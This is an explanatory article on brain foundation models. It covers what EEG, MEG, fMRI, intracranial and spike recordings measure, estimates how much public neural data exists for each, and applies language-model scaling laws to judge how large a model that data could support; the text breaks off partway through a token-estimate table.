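# Data scarcity limits on foundation models trained on neural recordings

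## What are brain foundation models, and why does data limit them?

A brain foundation model is a machine-learning model that researchers train once on many recordings of brain activity and then adapt to many tasks, such as detecting seizures or turning attempted speech into text. The approach comes from language AI, where developers once built a separate model for each task but now adapt one large model trained on a broad collection of text. BENDR, a model for recordings from the scalp, appeared in 2021, and researchers have since built similar models for most methods of recording human brain activity. The approach needs a very large amount of training data, but brain recordings are slow and expensive to make.

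### What the recordings measure

A neural recording is a measurement of brain activity over time, and a modality is a method of making one. Modalities differ in what they measure, their resolution and their cost.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure voltage from small currents that flow when neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, receive signals from other neurons. One neuron's current is too weak to detect. Each electrode picks up the average activity of tens of millions of neurons, according to *Bio-robotics research for non-invasive myoelectric neural interfaces for upper-limb prosthetic control*, and the skull blurs the signal. EEG therefore tracks changes within milliseconds but locates them only to within centimetres, a limit that *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* describes.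 Eye movements, muscles and sweat add voltages of their own. Neuro-GPT, an EEG foundation model from 2024, reads 22 channels (one per electrode) at 250 samples per second, according to the *Systematic review of self-supervised foundation models for brain network representation using electroencephalography* (2026). EEG is comparatively cheap. Margolis, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-level obstacles and initiatives to improve representation in fetal, infant, and toddler neuroimaging samples*, put the price of a system with up to 32 electrodes at hundreds to a few thousand dollars, and that of a high-quality laboratory or hospital system at $100,000 or more. Staff must still recruit each participant, fit the cap and supervise the session.

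Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same currents produce. Brain, skull and scalp conduct electricity very differently, but magnetic fields pass through all of them almost unchanged, as Qin, Cao and colleagues explain in *The dual future of OPM-MEG* (2026). MEG therefore matches the timing of EEG and can locate activity to within millimetres. The fields are about a hundred million times weaker than ordinary magnetic interference, according to *Analyzing Information Exchange in Parkinson’s Disease via Eigenvector Centrality*, so the machine needs a magnetically shielded room, which alone can cost millions of dollars. Conventional sensors work only at about -269°C, so they sit in a rigid helmet with liquid helium. A typical machine has up to 300 channels, according to *Paediatric magnetoencephalography and its role in neurodevelopmental disorders*, and takes about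 1,200 samples per second. *Pediatric magnetoencephalography* cites an estimate that no more than 200–300 machines exist in the world. Newer wearable sensors need no helium and should be cheaper, though they still need shielding.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen instead of electrical activity. Active neurons use oxygen, and within about two seconds the body sends them more fresh blood than they need. Blood that has given up its oxygen weakens the scanner's signal, so the extra fresh blood strengthens it. The change is typically only 0.6–0.8% of the baseline and peaks 4–6 seconds after the neurons become active, according to Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026) in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance...*. A scanner measures the brain as a grid of small blocks called voxels. In an ordinary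 experiment reported in *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation*, the voxels were 3 millimetres wide and a full picture took two seconds. Slight head movements can swamp the signal, and so can changes in breathing, because carbon dioxide in the blood widens vessels across the whole brain. Margolis and colleagues put the cost of a scanner at about $1 million per tesla of field strength, and modern fMRI studies use 3 tesla or more.

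Intracranial EEG (iEEG) measures voltage inside the skull. Surgeons either lay electrodes on the brain's surface (electrocorticography, or ECoG) or insert thin probes into it (stereo-EEG, or SEEG). Each contact picks up neurons across several cubic millimetres, according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, puts the number at about 500,000 neurons and the signal-to-noise ratio at roughly 100 times that of scalp EEG. For *Neural interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning*, researchers in Grenoble and Lyon recorded sixteen patients, each with 5–17 probes of 8–18 contacts, at 512 or 1,024 samples per second. iEEG requires brain surgery, and the risks restrict it almost entirely to people with drug-resistant epilepsy, as *A scalable platform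 for acquisition of high-fidelity human intracranial EEG* explains. Doctors also place the probes where they suspect seizures begin, so coverage differs from patient to patient.

Spike recordings register the firing of single neurons or small groups of them. A surgeon implants a microelectrode array, a chip about 4 millimetres across, and software counts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold. Spikes are brief, so the equipment samples the voltage 30,000 times per second. These recordings come from very few people. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* describes 256 electrodes in one participant, and *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* draws on two.

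| Modality | What the sensor picks up | Example set-up | Spatial detail | Raw values per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | 22 channels at 250 samples per second | Centimetres | 5,500 |
| MEG | Magnetic field outside the head | 300 channels at 1,200 samples per second | Millimetres | 360,000 |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | About 230,000 voxels every 2 seconds | About 3 millimetres | About 115,000 |
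| iEEG | Voltage on or in the brain | 40–306 contacts at 512 or 1,024 samples per second | A few millimetres | About 20,000–310,000 |
| Spikes | Firing of neurons near each electrode | 256 electrodes at 30,000 samples per second | Single neurons | 7.7 million |

The last column, channels multiplied by samples per second, is a poor guide to how much a model can learn. At high sampling rates, successive values are nearly the same, and neighbouring sensors pick up many of the same neurons. An hour of MEG yields about 65 times as many numbers as an hour of 22-channel EEG, but far less than 65 times as much information about the brain.

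### How a model learns from recordings

A foundation model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error.

The model processes its input in units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. A brain signal has no words, so designers must choose where to cut it. Most models use patches that last between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds, and the field has not settled on a best length, according to *A Roadmap for MEG Foundation Models* (Thölke, Abdelhedi and colleagues, 2026). MEG-GPT, an early model for MEG, instead works with estimates of activity in 52 brain regions and translates each stretch of signal into an entry from a fixed codebook, which serves as a kind of vocabulary.

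Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It is usually self-supervised, meaning the model learns by predicting parts of its own input, so the recordings need no labels. In masked prediction, the model fills in hidden patches from the surrounding ones. In next-token prediction, the model predicts what comes next from the recording so far, as a language model does with words.

With either exercise, a model can learn patterns that nobody labelled. For example, about two seconds before a person moves a hand, a rhythm of 8–12 cycles per second starts to weaken over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head. A model that fills gaps in such recordings well has probably learned that pattern, which a program for decoding movement also needs. But much of a raw brain signal is noise that no model could predict. Thölke and colleagues warn that a model that must reproduce the raw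 MEG signal uses much of its capacity on that noise. MEG-GPT's codebook is partly a way to avoid this problem.

After pretraining, researchers test the model on downstream tasks, such as classifying sleep stages. They can fine-tune it, which means training some or all of its parameters further on labelled examples from the task. Or they can freeze the model and train only a simple linear classifier on its outputs, which is called a linear probe. The probe shows more clearly what pretraining achieved, because fine-tuning can repair poor features. Fine-tuned scores tend to be higher for that reason, and Thölke and colleagues caution that they can make a model look better than it is when reported alone.

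A fair test also needs data that the model has not seen, and the safest way to ensure this with brain recordings is to split them by person. Recordings can carry signatures that identify an individual, as Csaky points out in *Foundational Human Modeling*, a research roadmap. Suppose a researcher cuts each patient's recording into ten-second pieces and assigns them at random to the training set or the test set. The model can then recognise a patient and repeat that patient's diagnosis without having learned anything about the disease. Keeping all of a person's recordings in the same set prevents this. Thölke and colleagues recommend checking participants and sessions individually, since the same recording may appear in several public collections. Reserving people for testing leaves fewer for pretraining, which is a problem when data is short. For MEG, Thölke and colleagues expect most datasets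 to go to pretraining, leaving little for tests.

### Why researchers want these models

The oldest motive is to decode movement and speech for people who have lost them. A brain–computer interface turns brain signals into commands for a cursor, a speech program or a robotic arm. These interfaces already work without foundation models. Jain and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies with 329 stroke patients, in which patients who trained with an EEG interface regained more arm function than controls did. But signals differ from person to person, so an interface normally has to be trained from scratch for each user. A model already trained on recordings from many people might need only a little data from a new user.

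Brain foundation models are attractive in medicine because labels are scarcer than recordings. A specialist has to mark where a seizure starts or confirm a diagnosis, but pretraining can use unlabelled recordings. In their review *Foundation and Large-Scale AI Models in Neuroscience*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) credit large models with predicting seizures and detecting signs of neurodegenerative disease years before symptoms. Thölke and colleagues are more reserved, noting that larger EEG models have not reliably generalised better than smaller ones under matched conditions.

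Neuroscientists hope to learn from the models themselves. A model of MEG, for instance, might show how activity evoked by a spoken word spreads over milliseconds from hearing areas to the rest of the cortex. Accurate decoding is not enough for this, because it shows only that the information is present somewhere in the model. Thölke and colleagues set a harder test, in which the model should reveal some structure in brain activity that nobody had described, and conventional analysis should then confirm it.

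Csaky proposes a different use, training AI systems on brain signals. Language models learn mostly from what people write, which is the end product of thought. A brain recording made while someone reads or plays a game would capture some of what happens between seeing and acting. Csaky calls this "privileged information", a machine-learning term for extra signals that a model has during training but doesn't need afterwards. One version of the plan trains a single model on a stream that mixes brain tokens with tokens for text, images, sound and actions. Another trains a separate brain model and uses it to guide an AI agent. The larger plan remains a proposal, though Csaky cites small precedents, including work in which researchers tuned speech models on fMRI data and improved their performance on other tasks. The plan also requires recordings of people speaking or acting freely, which Csaky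 acknowledges are scarce; most available recordings are of people listening or watching films.

### Why the data is short

All of these plans need neural data, which is slow and expensive to collect. The text that trained language models already existed, and a developer could copy millions of pages at almost no cost, whereas ordinary life leaves no record of people's brain activity. Each hour of neural data requires someone to spend an hour attached to a machine, usually with trained staff present, and recording two people at once generally takes two machines. For fMRI, *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) assumes $500–1,000 per hour of scanning plus $500–1,000 in overheads for each participant. At those prices, scanning 1,000 people for half an hour each costs between $750,000 and $1.5 million and yields 500 hours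 of data. Hospitals do produce EEG and iEEG as a by-product of care, and most brain foundation models so far use those modalities because large collections exist, according to *MEG-Mamba* (2026), a paper on a new MEG model. But hospital recordings come mostly from people who are ill, and researchers can't copy them as freely as web pages because privacy rules and the terms of each patient's consent govern their use.

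## How much public neural data exists?

Outside researchers can obtain roughly 330,000–490,000 hours of human EEG, more than half of it from people asleep. A restricted Harvard database probably adds at least 140,000 hours. Far less data is available from other methods, with 15,000–23,000 hours of resting-state fMRI (scans of people lying still with no task), several thousand hours of intracranial EEG and one or two thousand hours of MEG. These are estimates, because nobody keeps a complete register.

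The totals also depend on the unit. Hours measure recording time. Channel-hours multiply that time by the number of sensors, so an hour of EEG with 20 electrodes makes 20 channel-hours. Counting people measures how many different brains a model can learn from. A collection can be large by one measure and small by another. One speech dataset has 175 hours of EEG from a single person, while a Polish clinical collection has about 22 minutes each from 55,000 people.

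### What one registry lists

Both of those examples come from a registry of 37 "semi-public" datasets in the appendix to Csaky's roadmap. Its entries add up as follows.

| Modality | Datasets | People | Hours | Channel-hours | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 14 | 73,400 | 50,000 | 1.26 million | Temple University Hospital, 27,000 hours |
| iEEG | 5 | 416 | 3,440 | 314,000 | AJILE12, 1,280 hours |
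| MEG | 12 | 1,860 | 1,120 | 290,000 | Cam-CAN, 210 hours |
| fMRI | 8 | 660 | 1,070–1,170 | – | Spacetop, 600 hours |
| Spikes | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | Handwriting, 10 hours |

Two datasets combine several modalities and appear in more than one row, which is why the fMRI figure is a range. Csaky describes the counts as approximate and advises readers to check them against the datasets.

The largest entry, 27,000 hours, is plausible. Temple University's *Electroencephalography (EEG) Resources* offers 26,846 clinical recordings from 2002–2017, so each would average about an hour, which is reasonable for a hospital. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of patients at over 14,000, close to the registry's 15,000. An introductory page from Temple University lists "over 60,000 EEGs" from 2002 to the present, which may include later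 recordings or count the separate files that make up one session. The smaller number is safer to use because it describes the release that researchers can download.

The second-largest entry, the Polish Elmiko corpus, accounts for 20,000 hours, or 40% of the registry's EEG. It is much harder to check than the Temple corpus, because the registry links to a journal article for Elmiko but to the corpus's own site for Temple. Without Elmiko, the EEG total falls to 30,000 hours.

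One check on the iEEG figures is *Where can I find open access MEG/EEG data?*, a list of open datasets from FieldTrip, a free toolbox for analysing brain recordings. It gives 251 patients and 700 sessions for the Restoring Active Memory (RAM) project, with 100–200 electrodes per patient. The registry's 1,000 hours would then average about 86 minutes per session, a reasonable length for a memory experiment. Both sources also give 34 patients for a collection of recordings from the brain's surface.

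Two MEG entries in the registry need correcting, but the corrections nearly cancel out. The registry lists 210 hours for Cam-CAN, a Cambridge study of ageing, while Thölke and colleagues report about 160 hours from 641 people. A second phase listed in the registry, in which people watched films, may explain the gap. The registry also lists 50 hours for LibriBrain, a set of recordings of one person listening to audiobooks. The new version, LibriBrain100, has about 104 hours from 33 people, though about 80 of those hours come from one of them.

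### The larger archives

The registry leaves out most of the small studies that laboratories share online. Many of these are on OpenNeuro, a free repository for brain imaging, or NEMAR, a related site for EEG, MEG and iEEG. EEGDash's *The open catalog of EEG / MEG datasets* indexes both. As of August 2026, it covered 736 datasets with 40,361 subjects, 222,750 recordings and 85,298 hours of signal, an average of 23 minutes per recording and about two hours per subject. EEGDash links to the raw recordings rather than storing them, and provides software to download them.

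EEG accounts for 571 of the datasets, iEEG for 73 and MEG for 55. Another 22 use near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen, and the rest combine methods. The catalogue doesn't split its hours by modality, but most are presumably EEG. The Temple and Elmiko collections are on neither OpenNeuro nor NEMAR, so nearly all of the catalogue's data is in addition to the registry's EEG.

Sleep laboratories have produced much more. A full overnight sleep study normally includes EEG, because specialists use it to identify sleep stages. The main archive is the US National Sleep Research Resource (NSRR). *The National Sleep Research Resource* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports data from 46,214 subjects, but that figure overstates how many people had EEG recorded. It includes people who only filled in surveys or wore a movement sensor, and many others who took a simplified home test that measures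 breathing and heart rate but not brain activity. One of the biggest studies, of Hispanic and Latino adults in the US, used this kind of home test for all 12,088 of its recordings.

The human studies that include EEG total about 33,000 nights from about 27,000 people, or 230,000–300,000 hours at seven to nine hours a night. A recent benchmark, *NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this is about right. It combines 15 sleep datasets, apparently including several of the same cohorts, and contains about 201,000 hours from 15,800 patients.

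The Harvard Electroencephalography Database may be larger still. *Harvard Electroencephalography Database* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes 284,341 recordings of 108,341 patients, made at four Boston hospitals between 2003 and 2024. More than half of the patients have only one recording, but one has 151. The paper gives no total in hours. If every recording were a routine clinical EEG, which lasts about half an hour, the database would hold about 142,000 hours. But it also includes recordings from epilepsy monitoring and intensive care, which can continue for days. Sun and colleagues report that about 250,000 of the more than one million EEG tests in the US each year are continuous recordings in critical care. If a quarter of the Harvard recordings lasted 24 hours and the rest half an hour, the total would be about 1.8 million hours, more than all the other collections combined.

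Other sources are much smaller than these archives. FieldTrip lists TDBRAIN, with resting EEG from 1,274 psychiatric patients, and LEMON, with 228 healthy adults. A search for EEG on PhysioNet, an older archive of medical signals, returns only 28 results, some of which have restricted access.

For fMRI, the registry covers only experiments in which people watched, listened or did something. The big cohorts instead scanned thousands of people at rest. Multiplying people by minutes gives a rough estimate of their size:

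| Cohort | People | Minutes of rest per person | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank (British adults) | 100,000 | 6 | 10,000 |
| ABCD (US children, first visit) | 11,900 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Human Connectome Project, HCP (young US adults) | 1,200 | 60 | 1,200 |

This makes about 15,000 hours. ABCD invites the children back for another scan every two years, and three complete visits would raise the total to about 23,000. The usable amount is smaller, because some participants miss visits and researchers discard scans in which a child moved too much. But all three cohorts also include scans from short tasks. UK Biobank's task lasts about four minutes and would add up to 6,700 hours. The estimate is consistent with the 6,700 hours that Hanley and colleagues say went into BrainLM, an fMRI model trained largely on UK Biobank.

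Most spike recordings, by contrast, come from animals. The main archive is DANDI, which the US BRAIN Initiative supports. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that run the same experiment on mice, has released recordings of about 620,000 neurons from 139 animals. Each session lasts roughly an hour, so the release covers only several hundred hours, though each hour captures hundreds of neurons at once. The registry has just one human spike dataset, which contains ten hours of recordings from a person who imagined writing by hand. Other groups have released speech and movement data from a few more participants.

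The table below brings the main human collections together. The hours for the NSRR, the Harvard database and the fMRI cohorts are estimates.

| Collection | People | Hours | Channels | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSRR (sleep EEG) | 27,000 | 230,000–300,000 | Usually a few EEG channels | Application; some datasets exclude commercial use |
| Harvard database (EEG) | 108,341 | 142,000 to over 1 million | About 20 | Credentialed researchers only, on a cloud platform |
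| EEGDash catalogue (mostly EEG) | Up to 40,361 | 85,298 | Varies | Mostly open download |
| Temple (EEG) | 15,000 | 27,000 | 20 | Signed form; commercial use allowed |
| Elmiko (EEG) | 55,000 | 20,000 | 20 | Unclear |
| AJILE12 (iEEG) | 12 | 1,280 | 64 | Open download |
| RAM (iEEG) | 251 | 1,000 | 100–200 | Public release |
| Cam-CAN (MEG) | 650 | 160–210 | 306 | Application |
| LibriBrain100 (MEG) | 33 | 104 | 306 | Public release |
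| UK Biobank (resting fMRI) | 100,000 | 10,000 | Whole brain | Application and fee |
| ABCD (resting fMRI) | 11,900 | 4,000 per visit | Whole brain | Application |
| HCP (resting fMRI) | 1,200 | 1,200 | Whole brain | Registration and data-use terms |

### Why published totals differ

Adding up the archives would count many recordings twice. The Nationwide Children's Hospital sleep collection, for example, is on both the NSRR and PhysioNet. It has 3,984 studies, or roughly 32,000 hours, so counting it twice would add more than the whole Temple corpus. Temple distributes seven corpora, but six are annotated selections that link back to the main one. One of the six, a seizure corpus, is also a standard test set for seizure detection, so it appears again in benchmark totals.

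The same problem occurs within a single catalogue. EEGDash lists 22 releases of the Healthy Brain Network (HBN), a New York study of about 3,000 children and young people. Some are "mini" versions for tutorials, such as a 20-person version of a release with 533 people. OpenNeuro also has HBN recordings under its own identifiers. Removing these duplicates could reduce the catalogue's count of people by several thousand. It would barely change the total hours, because the registry lists 2,000 hours for the whole study. The Harvard hospitals also share some patients, so their separate counts add up to 836 more than the number of unique patients.

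Counting channel-hours instead of hours makes a bigger difference. The registry has 45 times as much EEG as MEG in hours, but only about four times as much in channel-hours, because most of the EEG uses about 20 electrodes and most of the MEG uses 248 or more sensors. Sleep data also counts for less in channel-hours. Sun and colleagues note that sleep datasets often have few EEG channels, since many of the original studies were about the heart and breathing. With two EEG channels per night, the NSRR's 33,000 nights would make about 530,000 channel-hours, roughly the same as Temple's 27,000 hours with 20 electrodes. However, channel-hours overstate how much data recordings with many sensors contain, because the signals of neighbouring sensors overlap.

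Public datasets range from anonymous downloads to data that require a legal agreement. A researcher can load most of the EEGDash datasets with a line of code. Temple requires a signed form and usually replies within 24 to 48 hours. It allows commercial use and will copy the corpus onto an 8-terabyte drive that the researcher mails to Philadelphia. A committee reviews each NSRR request within one to two weeks, according to the Sleep Research Society's *Unlock new opportunities in sleep research with the NSRR*. By early 2024 the archive had received 7,820 requests and granted 4,989. Zhang and colleagues explain that most of the others failed because the proposed use went beyond what the participants had consented to, as when a company asked for data that could not be used commercially.

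The Harvard database has the strictest terms of the large EEG collections. Users need credentials and must sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify patients. They then work on a cloud platform and cannot download the recordings directly. Companies need a separate agreement. A developer who wants to pool the Harvard data with other archives would have to copy the other archives' data to that platform, if their terms allow it.

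These differences matter because a few datasets hold most of the data. Temple and Elmiko make up 94% of the registry's EEG hours, and three datasets make up 95% of its iEEG hours. If one of the large archives changed its terms, the EEG available to developers could fall by half.

### What people were doing during the recordings

Most hours of public neural data come from people who were asleep or lying still in a clinic. *NeuroAtlas* (Kontras et al.), the largest EEG benchmark so far, is meant to cover several fields, but about 201,000 of its roughly 260,000 hours are sleep recordings and 58,000 are epilepsy monitoring. Only 170 hours, less than 0.1%, are brain–computer interface recordings, such as those of people imagining a movement or picking out letters on a screen.

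The registry's labels show a similar gap. Csaky marks datasets in which people produce behaviour, such as speaking, moving or playing a game, and these total about 2,160 hours, or 4% of the registry. More than half of those hours come from AJILE12, which contains recordings of 12 epilepsy patients moving about in their hospital beds. EEG accounts for 757 hours and fMRI for 116. No MEG dataset in the registry has the label, though Thölke and colleagues mention one of people typing that academic researchers can request. Recordings of people speaking total only about 270 hours, and 175 of those are from one person.

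Listening and reading are somewhat better covered. The registry has about 770 hours of people listening to or reading stories, sentences or audiobooks, nearly half of it fMRI, and LibriBrain's growth brings the total to about 820. Not all of this is natural language, since some of the sentences in MOUS, a Dutch study of 204 people, had their words scrambled, according to FieldTrip.

The registry overcounts recordings made with films and other naturalistic material. It labels all 2,000 hours of HBN as naturalistic because the participants watched films, but EEGDash lists ten experimental set-ups in the first HBN release alone. The registry also applies this label to 1,000 hours of iEEG from a seizure dataset, which are probably ordinary hospital monitoring. Without these two datasets, only about 1,600 hours of naturalistic recordings remain, including most of the listening and reading data.

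The small laboratory studies do not fill the gap. Of the EEGDash datasets with a known experimental type, about 60% are visual and only 17 datasets are motor. Many visual experiments show brief pictures or flashes hundreds of times, which lets scientists average the responses but gives a model little variety to learn from.

For intracranial data, the number of people is the tighter limit. The registry has 416 people, fewer than a single sleep cohort. The 73 iEEG datasets in EEGDash might add about 1,500 if each had 20 patients, but some patients took part in several experiments and would be counted more than once. Because surgeons place electrodes only where a patient needs them, even 1,500 people would leave some brain areas with few recordings.

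### A range for each modality

The ranges below exclude easily identified duplicates. For EEG outside sleep studies, the low end is Temple plus about 70,000 hours from the EEGDash catalogue. The high end counts the whole catalogue and adds Elmiko and the epilepsy data in *NeuroAtlas*, some of which overlaps with Temple. The high ends for iEEG and MEG assume that most of the smaller datasets in EEGDash are missing from the registry.

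| Modality | Hours | People | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, sleep studies | 230,000–300,000 | About 27,000 | High: the number of nights is known, and only their length is assumed |
| EEG, other, without Harvard | 100,000–190,000 | 50,000–110,000 | Medium: Elmiko and the overlaps are uncertain |
| EEG, Harvard | 142,000 to about 1.8 million | 108,341 | Low for hours, high for people |
| fMRI, at rest | 15,000–23,000 | About 113,000 | High for recorded time, lower for usable time |
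| fMRI, stories, films, games and speech | 1,000–3,000 | At least 660 | Low: OpenNeuro has many more studies than the registry |
| MEG | 1,100–2,500 | 1,900–3,500 | Medium: the largest datasets are well documented |
| iEEG | 3,500–10,000 | 400–1,900 | Low: one long hospital recording project can shift the total |
| Spikes, human | Tens to a few hundred | A few dozen at most | Low: the data is scattered across small releases |

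## How much data would language-model scaling laws call for?

If brain models needed as much data for their size as language models do, all public MEG would be enough to train a model with about 80–180 million parameters, and public EEG outside the Harvard database would be enough for one with 440–790 million. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion. These estimates come from converting hours of recording into tokens and then applying a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data and training computation. The conversion to tokens is the less certain step, because the same MEG recordings can yield 150 million tokens or 10 billion, depending on how a designer divides them.

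### From hours to tokens

The simplest token is a patch, a short stretch of signal from a single channel. The number of tokens in a collection is then its channel-hours times 3,600, divided by the patch length in seconds. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), a study of EEG models with up to 1.97 billion parameters, uses one-second patches sampled 200 times per second, so each token represents 200 numbers. The model processes the signal in windows of about 256 tokens, which could be 16 seconds from 16 electrodes or 4 seconds from 64. The study's largest collection has 79,910 hours of EEG in 35.2 million windows, or about 9 billion tokens.

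Shorter patches produce more tokens from the same signal. In *DIVER-1*, Han, Gwon and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of an iEEG model on the same 5,310 hours of recordings from 37 people, or 352,000 channel-hours. These recordings yield 1.27 billion tokens with one-second patches and 12.7 billion with 0.1-second patches. An earlier iEEG model, Brant, had 281,000 channel-hours but used six-second patches, which gave it only 169 million tokens. Han and colleagues point out that their two versions have 7.5 and 75 times as many tokens as Brant. Most of that difference comes from the shorter patches, since DIVER-1 has only 25% more channel-hours.

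Designers choose a patch length to suit the task. The version of DIVER-1 with 0.1-second patches did best at decoding what people saw and heard during films, where speech sounds change within a fraction of a second. The version with one-second patches did best at detecting seizures, which last much longer.

Some developers train a second network, called a tokenizer, as in MEG-GPT, to translate the signal into codebook entries instead of using patches directly. One half of the tokenizer compresses a stretch of signal and replaces the result with the closest entry in the codebook. The other half rebuilds the signal from the entry numbers alone. Training adjusts both halves and the codebook until the rebuilt signal resembles the original. However, Thölke and colleagues cite comparisons in which a simple fixed rule for turning MEG samples into tokens did about as well as a learned tokenizer.

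Csaky (2026), in *Scaling Next-Brain-Token Prediction for MEG*, used a learned codebook for FlatGPT, a model that predicts MEG one token at a time. Csaky first reduces each recording to 68 brain regions with 100 samples per second, or 6,800 numbers per second. The tokenizer shortens the time axis fourfold, to 25 steps per second, and divides each step into 4 parallel streams that mix signals from all the regions. Each stream then gets 4 codebook entries. The first is the closest match to the signal, the second is the closest match to whatever the first entry missed, and so on. The token rate is therefore

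100 samples × 4 streams × 4 entries ÷ 4 = 400 tokens per second,

or 1.44 million per hour. FlatGPT's 420 hours of training data come to about 605 million tokens, for a model with 336 million parameters. (The two collections behind those hours, Cam-CAN and OMEGA, have only about 360 hours in Csaky's registry, so the registry's MEG total may be somewhat low.)

The rebuilt signals had a correlation of 0.944 with the originals, though the fastest rhythms were slightly too weak. When Csaky halved the number of time steps or streams again, the correlation fell to 0.9 or lower. It would therefore be hard to describe these recordings in far fewer tokens of this kind without losing detail.

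### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss falls in a predictable way as the model grows. Loss is the standard measure of a model's error, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, write the relationship as

L = c + A/x^α

Here L is the loss, and x is the quantity the developer increases, such as the number of parameters or tokens. The constant c is a floor the loss approaches but never reaches, A sets the scale, and α sets how quickly the loss falls. If α were 0.1, a tenfold increase in x would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor.

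Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use extra computation mostly to train larger models. For a tenfold increase in computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much data. Later work overturned this recommendation, which would have suited a field with little data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

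L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, all of them new to the model. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The values of E, A, B, α and β come from the fit.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. For that amount of computation, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in N would reduce it by as much as a 1% increase in D. Because α and β turned out to be similar, N and D should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, a developer should make both the model and its dataset about three times larger. Two other methods gave nearly the same answer.

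Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that had trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has since become a rule of thumb. Hoffmann and colleagues traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the schedule for shrinking the adjustments to a model's parameters during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. They had also trained mostly very small models.

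Researchers have since qualified the rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and challenged the confidence intervals around the fitted constants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that 20 to 1 is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often go far beyond it, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a larger one. The most important change for brain data comes from *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), which found that the best amount of data for a given model size is constant when measured in bytes of text, not in tokens.

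### What repeated passes are worth

The Hoffmann formula assumes that a model sees each token once. A developer with little data can instead go through it several times. To measure what those extra passes are worth, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They replaced D in the Hoffmann formula with an effective amount of data, D′:

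D′ = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. R* is a constant that describes how quickly repeated tokens lose their value, and it came out at about 15 for text. The formula follows from the assumption that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. It gives these values:

| Passes through the data | Equivalent passes' worth of new data |
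|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| No limit | 16 |

Four passes through the same text are therefore nearly as good as one pass through four times as much text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made one pass through 178 billion tokens. Beyond about 16 passes, the gains shrink quickly. The formula underestimates the loss in the most extreme cases, because in some runs with many passes the loss started to rise again.

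The value of R* also depends on the kind of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same formula to compare language models that predict the next word with diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden words. The diffusion models did better when data was scarce. Many brain models also train by restoring hidden patches, so they may benefit from more passes than the figure of 15 implies.

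### The gap

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model of FlatGPT's size would need 6.7 billion tokens, or about 4,700 hours of MEG. That is 11 times the data FlatGPT was trained on and two to four times all public MEG data.

In theory, repeating the data closes part of this gap. FlatGPT made eight passes through its data. By the Muennighoff formula, these are equivalent to 4 billion new tokens, or 60% of the target, and about 18 passes would reach it. But Csaky stopped after eight, based on results on a separate dataset. Repeated MEG may lose its value faster than repeated text. Or, because the separate dataset came from a different study with different tasks, the model may have already learned everything in its training data that carried over to that dataset.

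The next table applies the 20-to-1 rule to the public data for each modality. It assumes one-second patches for EEG and iEEG, with 20 electrodes for most EEG, two for sleep studies, and 90 contacts for iEEG, about the average in the registry. It uses FlatGPT's token rate for MEG. For fMRI, it divides the cortex into 100 regions, as *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (Ye, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does. It assumes one fMRI token per region every 7.2 seconds because the blood response takes about that long to rise and peak.

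| Public recordings | Hours | Tokens per hour | Total tokens | Model size at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, other than sleep and Harvard | 100,000–190,000 | 72,000 | 7–14 billion | 360–680 million |
| EEG, sleep studies | 230,000–300,000 | 7,200 | 1.7–2.2 billion | 80–110 million |
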